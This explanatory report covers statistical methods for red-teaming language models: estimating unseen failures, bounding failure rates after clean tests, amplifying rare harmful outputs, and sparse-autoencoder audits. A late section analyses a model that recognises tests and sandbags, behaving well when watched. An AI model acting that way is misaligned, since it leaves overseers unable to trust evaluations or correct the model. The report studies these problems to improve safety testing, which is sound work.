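In the example, a team with 1,000 queries would find about 10 singletons and estimate a 1 per cent chance that the next query finds a new type of failure, which matches the table. With 10,000 queries it would find about 47 and estimate 0.47 per cent. A team can count the singletons in a random tenth of its own queries to estimate what a search of that size would have missed.

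The estimate gets less reliable as the sample shrinks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimator to study factual errors, quotes a 2003 guarantee that holds for any probabilities. With 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most 5 percentage points for 10,000 queries and 16 points for 1,000. Those margins are too wide to help here, because the estimates are 1 per cent or less. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and the typical error in the 1,000-query example is about a third of a point.

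*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimator to fuzzing, a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme treated each path through the tested program's code as a species and borrowed the methods ecologists use to estimate how much of a forest's insect life their traps have caught.

In his main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had reached 447 paths exactly once, so about seven in every million further inputs would reveal a new path. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had been reached exactly once, and the rate had fallen to less than one in a million. Finding another path would then take about 15 minutes, up from a minute and a half at 12 hours. A tester who had to cut testing could stop this run and continue a more productive one.

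Estimating the number of types still missing is harder. Böhme used a formula from ecology, the Chao1 estimator, which also needs $f_2$, the number of types seen exactly twice:

$$\text{total types} \approx \text{types found} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

His figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The formula does much worse on the invented model. A search of 10,000 queries would find 83 types, 47 of them once and 18 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 140 when the true total is 1,110. A red team can use singletons to estimate how often unfamiliar failures would occur, but they give a poor estimate of how many types were too rare to appear in its search.

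Red teams have started to borrow these methods. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total probability of unseen failures and compares it with simple Good–Turing estimates. This limit stays valid however often the team checks it, whereas the ordinary guarantee assumes that the team fixed the number of queries in advance. A team short of money may be tempted to check after every batch and stop as soon as the estimate looks good, which gives it many chances to stop on an estimate that is low by luck.

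The estimator also needs a rule for what counts as one type of failure. A fuzzer can identify a path automatically, but a language model's failures are free text that someone has to sort. If the sorters treat every variation in wording as a new type, nearly every failure is a singleton and the estimate is far too high. If they use a few broad categories, hardly any are singletons and the estimate is close to zero.

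A further problem is that human testers' attempts are not random draws. According to *STAR* (2024), a paper on organising human red teams, people given an open-ended task tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and rewarding them for easily identified harms can strengthen this habit. Such a team sees the same failures repeatedly and finds few singletons, so its Good–Turing estimate is low. That estimate would be accurate only for queries that the same people would write in the same way. Böhme notes a similar limit in fuzzing, where the estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

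### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of flaws found grows with the budget, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Each doubling of inputs per minute added about the same number of new flaws, so each additional flaw required exponentially more inputs per minute. Finding the same flaws in half the time required only twice as many machines.

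They explain this with the S-shaped curves, each of which acts almost like a threshold when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Suppose flaws are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of rarity, with about as many between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in two million. Each doubling of the budget then lets the red team find roughly the same number of additional flaws, so the total found grows with the logarithm of the budget.

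Because the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of the budget, each halving of the budget loses the same number of flaws, and a tenfold cut loses 3.3 times that number. If each halving loses one flaw, a team that would have found 20 still finds almost 17 after a tenfold cut, while one that would have found 4 finds fewer than one. Each time the developer's budget is halved, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on more machines can also find one more flaw that the developer has missed.

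Böhme and Falk wrote about the effect of adding more machines, but their data can also be read as evidence about budget cuts. In their main experiments, they simulated eight machines working for 45 minutes by taking the record of one machine working for six hours and dividing the times by eight. The same record shows what a campaign misses by stopping after 45 minutes.

While the chance of finding a particular rare flaw is small, it is roughly proportional to the budget. In the invented model, cutting the budget from 10,000 queries to 1,000 lowers the chance of finding any given rare type from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A team worried about one specific catastrophic flaw therefore loses nine-tenths of its chance of finding it, even if its total number of findings falls much less.

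The logarithmic law from software testing depends on failure types being spread evenly across levels of rarity. The invented model has 100 times as many rare types as common ones, which is why a tenfold cut loses three-quarters of the findings. With only ten types at each of the three levels, the same cut would lower the findings from 16 to 11. A red team can get some idea of which case it faces by plotting the types found against the logarithm of the number of queries. A straight line fits the logarithmic law, and a line that bends upwards suggests that there are many rare types.

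Such a plot can still mislead a team that stops early. In one of the programs that Böhme and Falk tested, discovery unexpectedly sped up partway through, and they found two separate straight-line phases when they continued for three months. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme predicted that the fuzzer would have exercised 71.7 per cent of the program's statements five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. The fuzzer builds on inputs that have already reached new code, so one discovery can lead to many more. A human red team that follows up its own findings probably works in a similar way.

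### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

A failure type that never occurs in testing leaves no singletons to count. Jones and colleagues instead measure how close each query came to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that produces a refusal almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

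The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise with the number of queries, and extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, describes how. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Among the highest scores, the relationship should be close to a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

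They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test sample and extend the line to larger $n$. In terms of probabilities, this means $-\log p$ shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries.

For example, suppose that the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-9}$ and the top 1 in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. It should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold step, to 4 for the top 1 in 10,000, about 2.7 for the top 1 in 100,000 and about 1.8 for the top 1 in a million. The worst of a million queries would then produce the failure about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably miss it.

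The main experiments tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would give harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When a sample of 900 queries was used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Accuracy varied a good deal between settings, and the average error over all sample sizes and models in the main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

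Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability that no query in the sample exceeded. The average forecast was off by a factor of about six with 1,000 test queries and about seven with 100. Cutting the sample tenfold therefore made little difference, which is encouraging for a small team. With 100 ordinary tests, the same team would have seen no failures and learned much less.

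Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model per query but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. To count harmful answers in general, they had to sample 100 or more replies to each query.

The forecasts can also help a red team divide its compute between two models for writing test queries, where the better model uses 10 to 100 times as much compute per query. After a small trial of both, the forecasts picked the more productive option in 63 per cent of 223 cases, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. When the elicitation probabilities the two options reached differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time. The forecasts therefore help modestly in close cases and are more useful when a mistake would matter more. In one case, writing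 ten times as many queries with the low-compute model worked better than using the better model.

Their largest tests reached only about 1,000 times the size of the sample, and their forecast assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. Real attackers change their approach when one fails. Cutting the variety of test queries would therefore do damage that the forecast could not reveal, because a line fitted to a narrow sample would describe only queries like those in it.

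The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a different method, which uses a second model in which the behaviour is common. The tester blends the two models, measures the failure rate in blends where failures are frequent enough to count, and extrapolates back to the original model. The extrapolation relies on an empirical pattern that, according to the post, may not hold elsewhere.

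### What people find that programs miss

Replacing human testers with a program is one way to save money. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with the same number of queries for each method. The paper's program found 47 confirmed weaknesses, human experts found 12, and two other automated methods found 18 and 23.

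The program's own developers ran this test on a single model, and the detector that scores the answers is right 89 per cent of the time. An expert also takes much longer to write each query, so equal numbers of queries don't cost the same. With equal budgets, the program's advantage in the number of findings might be even larger.

However, the program had help from people. It started from example prompts that drew on vulnerability databases and academic papers, and it searched six categories of failure that Wei and colleagues had chosen. Finding something in all six counts as full coverage, so missing a serious failure outside them would not lower the score. People have to notice any further category themselves. A developer that dismisses its experts can keep such a program running on old examples, and the program's count of findings may stay high for some time while the examples go out of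 date.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) similarly presents automated tests as a complement to manual testing. Its automated tests produced tens of thousands of failures, including types that an earlier manual effort had not found, but the paper says they might still miss critical problems. A large set of failures can also contain many near-duplicates. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when testers sample a great many answers from a model, most are either its usual refusal or failures with much the same meaning.

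Evidence from software suggests that people keep finding new flaws for longer than simple fuzzers do. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power law that falls over time. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that the rate falls faster. Simple fuzzers had an $\alpha$ between 2 and 4. Participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report, had an $\alpha$ of about 0.4 as a group.

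If the number of flaws found on day $t$ is proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, a search cut from 100 days to 10 keeps 95 per cent of its findings when $\alpha$ is 2, but only 22 per cent when $\alpha$ is 0.4. Ending a fuzzing run early would therefore lose little, because the fuzzer would have few flaws left to find, while ending a bug bounty early would lose most of what its participants were going to report. These exponents come from software, and a bug bounty draws on a crowd with varied skills, so a few similar experts working on a language model might run out of new flaws much sooner.

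The choice of testers is therefore important in a small team. *STAR* warns that attacks often reflect the testers' own experience, and that adding more attacks is expensive and may only produce repeats. A team that has to cut half its testers will probably keep more coverage by retaining people with different backgrounds than by retaining the two or three who find the most failures of the same kind. The remaining testers should also share what they find. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that could not use one another's discoveries, they did little better than 32 fuzzers that did not learn from their discoveries at all.

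Red-teaming usually continues after release, so a cut can also build up over several rounds. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a bound for this case. If round $t$ finds and fixes a weakness with probability at least $q_t$, then

$$P(\text{weakness survives}) \le \prod_t (1-q_t) \le \exp\Big(-\sum_t q_t\Big)$$

Automated tests, human testers and reports of real incidents can all contribute to $q_t$, although an incident means that someone has already encountered the failure. If every round has a 20 per cent chance of finding a weakness, the weakness has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds. If halving the budget once lowers $q_t$ to 10 per cent, the chance of surviving ten rounds rises to 35 per cent, and further rounds still bring it down towards zero. But if $q_t$ starts at 20 per cent and halves after every round, the weakness has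 a 65 per cent chance of never being found.

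## When does a clean test result stop being evidence of safety?

Once a red team gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, later refusals don't change the fact that the model can do it. A test that produces only refusals shows much less, because the model may fail too rarely for the test to catch. Certifying that a failure is absent, or rare enough to accept, takes far more trials than finding one. A budget cut can therefore leave a developer unable to certify anything, even if it barely shortens the list of known failures.

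### What zero failures rule out

As in the red-teaming example, $n$ independent prompts all miss a failure of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Under this rule, 300 clean prompts rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, while 30 rule out only rates above about 10 per cent.

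Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised the rule in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. The usual margin-of-error formula hides the problem because it gives a margin of zero whenever the count is zero.

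AI developers also report zero counts. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a misgrading rate of up to 0.11 per cent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports a zero more usefully. It calculates an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-positive rate from zero false positives among 20 components, and compares that limit with a tolerance of 20 per cent chosen in advance.

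Even a low upper limit on the failure rate allows many failures once a model is in wide use. After 520 clean prompts the upper limit is 0.57 per cent. A model with that failure rate could fail 5,700 times a day if it got a million similar requests, yet it would have had about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

Repeating the test until it comes out clean weakens the evidence further. A model with a 1 per cent failure rate passes a 299-prompt test about 5 per cent of the time. If the developer patches only the exact prompts that failed, so the overall rate stays the same, and retests with new prompts each time, the chance of at least one clean result in ten attempts is 40 per cent. The running limit in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* can avoid this problem if the developer never restarts the count and counts a failure as new whenever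 the existing fixes would not handle it.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

The rule of three gives a limit but does not show how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, measures this with a likelihood ratio. It compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$, and divides the probability of a clean result under the first by its probability under the second:

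$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model has the elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, because safety reports most often claim a 50 per cent reduction.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated failure rate is 0.1 per cent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 per cent, a clean run is 0.77 times as likely under the elevated rate as under the acceptable one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the elevated rate at 44 per cent.

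Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u - p_s}$$

The table gives these numbers for four elevated rates, each compared with half that rate. The second column gives the exact form of the rule of three.

| Elevated rate | Prompts to rule it out at 95% | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
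|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The cut in the odds needed before release depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. If it would be $L$ times as bad, and the prior odds of an elevated rate are $O_0$, the rule that minimizes expected harm is to release only when the ratio is at or below $\tau = 1/(L\,O_0)$. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds, needs a hundredfold cut. With prior odds of one to ten, a tenfold cut is enough.

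Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move a belief within a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds that a model has an elevated failure rate if that rate is below about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, or one failure in 72,000 prompts. This boundary rises to $4.6\times10^{-5}$ if the developer wants a tenfold cut in the odds, and falls to $0.7\times10^{-5}$ if the alternative is a model that never fails instead of one that fails half as often. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because those rates are largely unmeasured.

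The preprint's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated failure rate of 1 per cent, a clean result gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate and a single failure gives 2.8, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. A single failure supports the lower rate because a model with the elevated rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. The comparison therefore does not mean that a clean run can outweigh proof of harm. Kaur treats that question separately. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can give it, but a clean benchmark is almost no evidence that it can't.

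### Smooth evidence and abrupt verdicts

The logarithm of $\Lambda_0$ is $n$ times a constant, so evidence measured in bits is proportional to the number of prompts (an elasticity of 1), and a tenth of the budget gives a tenth of the bits. A release decision, however, is yes or no. The next table shows, for three categories of harm, the factor by which a clean result cuts the odds of the elevated rate, again compared with half that rate.

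| Clean prompts per category | 1% category | 0.1% category | 0.01% category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 100 million | 149 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | over 100 million | 12 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 | over 100 million | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 154 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If the developer requires a tenfold cut, reducing the test from 5,000 prompts to 4,000 means the 0.1 per cent category can no longer be certified. The 1 per cent category stays certifiable down to 458 prompts, and the 0.01 per cent category could not be certified even with 5,000. Each category has its own threshold, like the ten harm categories in the earlier example, and here the release rule sets the thresholds. A developer with some idea of the rates it is worried about can calculate these thresholds before running the test.

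Testing less leaves the model unchanged but makes it more likely that a developer releases one that a larger test would have stopped. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts has a 0.7 per cent chance of getting through 5,000 prompts without a failure, and a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000. A developer who cuts the test from 5,000 prompts to 1,000 and still treats a clean result as a pass would therefore release such a model about 55 times as often.

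Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With AdvBench, the chance is 23 per cent.

### Fewer tests that discriminate better

The formula also applies to a search by skilled people or programs, if the failure rates are replaced by two other probabilities. One, $q_1$, is the chance that a complete search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and the other, $q_0$, is the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Each clean search then carries

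$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits. If a search succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one clean search is worth 3.17 bits, a ninefold cut in the odds. A fixed benchmark at a 0.1 per cent rate needs about 4,400 clean prompts to match it. Kaur chose the 90 and 10 per cent for illustration and has no measurements of a real red team behind them. The comparison also leaves out cost, and a long expert campaign may cost more than 4,400 automated prompts.

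Even when a search has a high success rate, a clean result is weak evidence of safety if the search succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against unsafe ones. If it succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five clean searches together can carry less evidence than one clean search that distinguishes the two much better. Kaur therefore argues that attack success rate is the wrong measure of how much reassurance a red team can provide.

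To estimate $q_1$, a team has to try its search on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a trial. Running only a few trials on the control is also risky. A search that succeeds in 9 of 10 trials could have a true success rate as low as 56 per cent, the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, one clean search would provide 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

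An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has run one search, and counting it as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial means starting again without shared notes, using a different tester or, if the tester is a program, a different random seed.

### Estimating a failure that is too rare to count

A tester can make a rare failure more common, then correct for this when estimating how often it normally occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first showed how much a small test can miss, using 313 harmful requests and five open models. When asked once for its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B,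 the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. A program judged the answers, and if it had wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would have flagged 63 per cent of requests. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the program's error rate was lower.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample $k$ answers $x_i$ from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

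$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the unsafe model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is one harmful answer in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would include no harmful answer 95 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

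The method, called importance sampling, fails when the unsafe version misbehaves in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the resulting error on Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to write secure code. They compared the model's token probabilities at two stages of training and amplified the difference in the reverse direction until insecure code became common. They then used one batch of about 1,000 labelled answers to estimate the trained model's failure rate in two ways. One was importance sampling. The other measured how fast the logarithm of the failure rate was changing and extended that trend in a straight line back to the trained model.

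Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates made by extending the line were within a factor of three of direct counts. The table shows four of the harder cases, in which the model had to write whole functions. Coverage here means the share of real failures whose code also appeared in the amplified batch.

| Coverage | Direct count of failures | Line estimate, relative to the count | Importance-sampling estimate, relative to the count |
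|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 12% | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate was 1.3 per cent of the true rate. A developer would have reported about 1.6 failures in a million instead of 1.2 in 10,000, with a 95 per cent interval of only 0.8 to 2 per cent of the true rate. The interval was narrow because it reflected only the kinds of failure in the batch. Extending the line did much better there, but its estimate was an eighth of the true rate in the second row and five times the true rate in the third. Outside an experiment, an auditor cannot calculate the coverage, because doing so requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

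The method still has a clear advantage when the budget is small. Reichherzer and colleagues found that its estimates got worse gradually as they used fewer labelled answers, whereas direct counting with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets. However, the tests cover only one model and short pieces of code, and the method needs access to token probabilities from both stages of training.

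Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. They tested two small models on events whose true probability can be calculated independently, such as a particular word appearing in the output. For single words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95 per cent of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Training the copy took 38,400 samples, so the method saves compute only for very rare events. On one set of tests, it used 59 times as much compute as direct counting for an event with a probability of 0.26 per cent, and used less only when the probability fell to somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights of the samples in a batch cannot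 rule out failures that the batch missed.

### When the prompts resemble one another

All these calculations treat prompts as independent draws, but benchmark writers often create families of prompts by paraphrasing a few templates. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 150, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run is 2 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent. Kaur considers this a rough shortcut and recommends a model in which each family has its own failure rate. With the same numbers, that model gives an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent.

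A developer can also use the wrong unit without noticing. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, as Kaur recounts, said that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts only about half were bad. These figures can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad, which is what users would experience.

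Even if test prompts are fully independent, a clean result bounds the failure rate only for prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising because most users are not attackers. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

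*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimate of a model's behaviour can depend on the choice of prompts. The researchers estimated how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens, using only the model's replies. Their program keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest replies, generates variations on them, and repeats until the replies reach that length, multiplying the probability by a tenth at each stage. For one Nemotron model, the estimate was 55 per cent with prompts built from the model's own vocabulary and 0.9 per cent with prompts built from another model's. Both estimates are for artificial prompts and don't predict how often real users would get replies this long.

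### When the model recognises the test

The most damaging failure of independence would come from a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Suppose we compare a safe model that never fails with an unsafe model that recognises a test with probability $s$. The unsafe model never fails when it recognises a test, but fails on a fraction $p$ of the prompts it takes to be real.

If the unsafe model judges each prompt separately, its failure rate in the test falls to $p(1-s)$, and the developer can make up for this with more prompts. At $s = 0.9$ it takes ten times as many. But if the model decides once, for the whole test, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

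$$\Lambda_0 = s + (1-s)(1-p)^n,$$

which never falls below $s$. At $s = 0.9$, a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of at most 1.11, whether the test has a hundred prompts or a hundred million. At $s = 0.5$ the limit is a factor of two. The curve of evidence against budget is then almost flat, so cutting a large test loses little, but only because most of its prompts were adding nothing.

Kaur makes the same point more generally with information theory. If all of a model's answers depend on a single decision about whether it is under test, the answers together cannot carry more information about its safety than that decision does. Kaur cites a 2025 paper by van der Weij and colleagues on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, as a reason to take this possibility seriously. The paper gives evidence that language models can sandbag, but the formula depends on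 how often a particular model recognises a particular test. Without a value for $s$, a developer cannot say how strongly a clean result supports the claim that the model is safe.

A model's ability to recognise tests also undermines the shortcuts. A positive control that doesn't hide its behaviour will make a search look more discriminating than it is. If the search succeeds against 90 per cent of open controls, but the real target recognises two-thirds of the searches and behaves well in them, the success rate falls to 30 per cent, and a clean search provides 0.36 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. A better control would be a model that has the dangerous capability and also conceals it when it suspects a test. The estimators that amplify rare failures have the same weakness, because they measure how a model responds to the test prompts. If those prompts look artificial, an accurate estimate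 for them may be a poor guide to how the model responds to real ones.

For harms below the boundary, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, such as examinations of a model's internal workings, trials of how much the model helps people do harm, and structured expert judgment. Nobody yet knows whether these would do better, because Kaur calculates a ceiling only for clean test results and leaves the others as an open problem.

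## What does an interpretability audit miss with less compute, access or effort?

One of Kaur's alternatives to ever larger benchmarks is to examine a model's internal workings. Auditors still need compute to build their tools, access to parts of the model that ordinary users never see, and time to follow up on what they notice.

An open-ended audit starts without a specific complaint. The auditors talk to the model, notice something odd, guess at a goal or habit that would explain it, and test the guess in further conversations. Tools that read the model's internal activity help mainly with forming the guess. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language models that carry out audits on their own. One of these agents examined a model's internal features, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. A few questions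 can test that guess, but an auditor who never thinks of it may not ask them.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces readable features

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept. The hypothesis behind this work is that the model represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and fits in more concepts than there are numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly.

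A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations $x$ from a constant $b$ and a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i(x)$ that is never negative:

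$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each direction used, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few directions. These directions are its features, and the full set is its dictionary. On average, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active on a token.

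To find out what a feature means, auditors collect the passages that activate it most and look for what the passages have in common, or have another language model do this. They can check the interpretation by forcing the feature to a high value. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the paper, reports that when the Anthropic team forced up a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When a feature for scam emails was forced up, the model wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write.

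### Each concept has a threshold

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Dead features, those never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2, 35 and 65 per cent of them respectively. When compute was divided optimally between features and training steps, the training loss fell smoothly as compute rose, roughly as a power law.

By contrast, whether a dictionary had a feature for a particular concept depended on how often the concept occurred in text. The team tested between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Common names almost always had their own feature and rare names did not. In each dictionary, a name's chance of having a feature passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. After the team rescaled for the number of live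 features, the three curves nearly coincided. The table uses exactly one divided by the number of live features, so the true thresholds are a little lower than those shown.

| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Mentions per billion tokens for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33.6 million | 11.7 million | 85 |

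A city that comes up 200 times in a billion tokens would probably have its own feature in only the largest of the three dictionaries. Even there, the team found features for just 60 per cent or so of London boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary represent finer versions of concepts that a smaller one already has. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

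### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

Suppose a model has learned a concept that occurs once in every billion tokens, perhaps the name of an obscure toxin. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live features to include one for that concept. The paper's largest dictionary had about 12 million, roughly 80 times too few.

The autoencoder also needs enough examples of each concept to learn it. If that number is fixed, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute varies with the number of features times the amount of text, so a dictionary with 80 times as many live features would take about 6,400 times as much compute.

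OpenAI's experiments point to a lower figure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the text needed to finish training on GPT-4's activations grew in proportion to the number of features raised to the power 0.65. On that trend the factor would be about 1,400, but they expect the trend to break because there would eventually be almost no relevant text for each feature.

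Both calculations also apply to reductions in compute. If the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features, an autoencoder with a tenth as many features needs a hundredth of the compute. Cutting the largest dictionary this way would lose the dedicated features for most concepts that occur between about 85 and 850 times per billion tokens, but keep those for more common concepts.

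A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor who scans feature descriptions for worrying labels would miss a worrying concept split this way if each label looked harmless.

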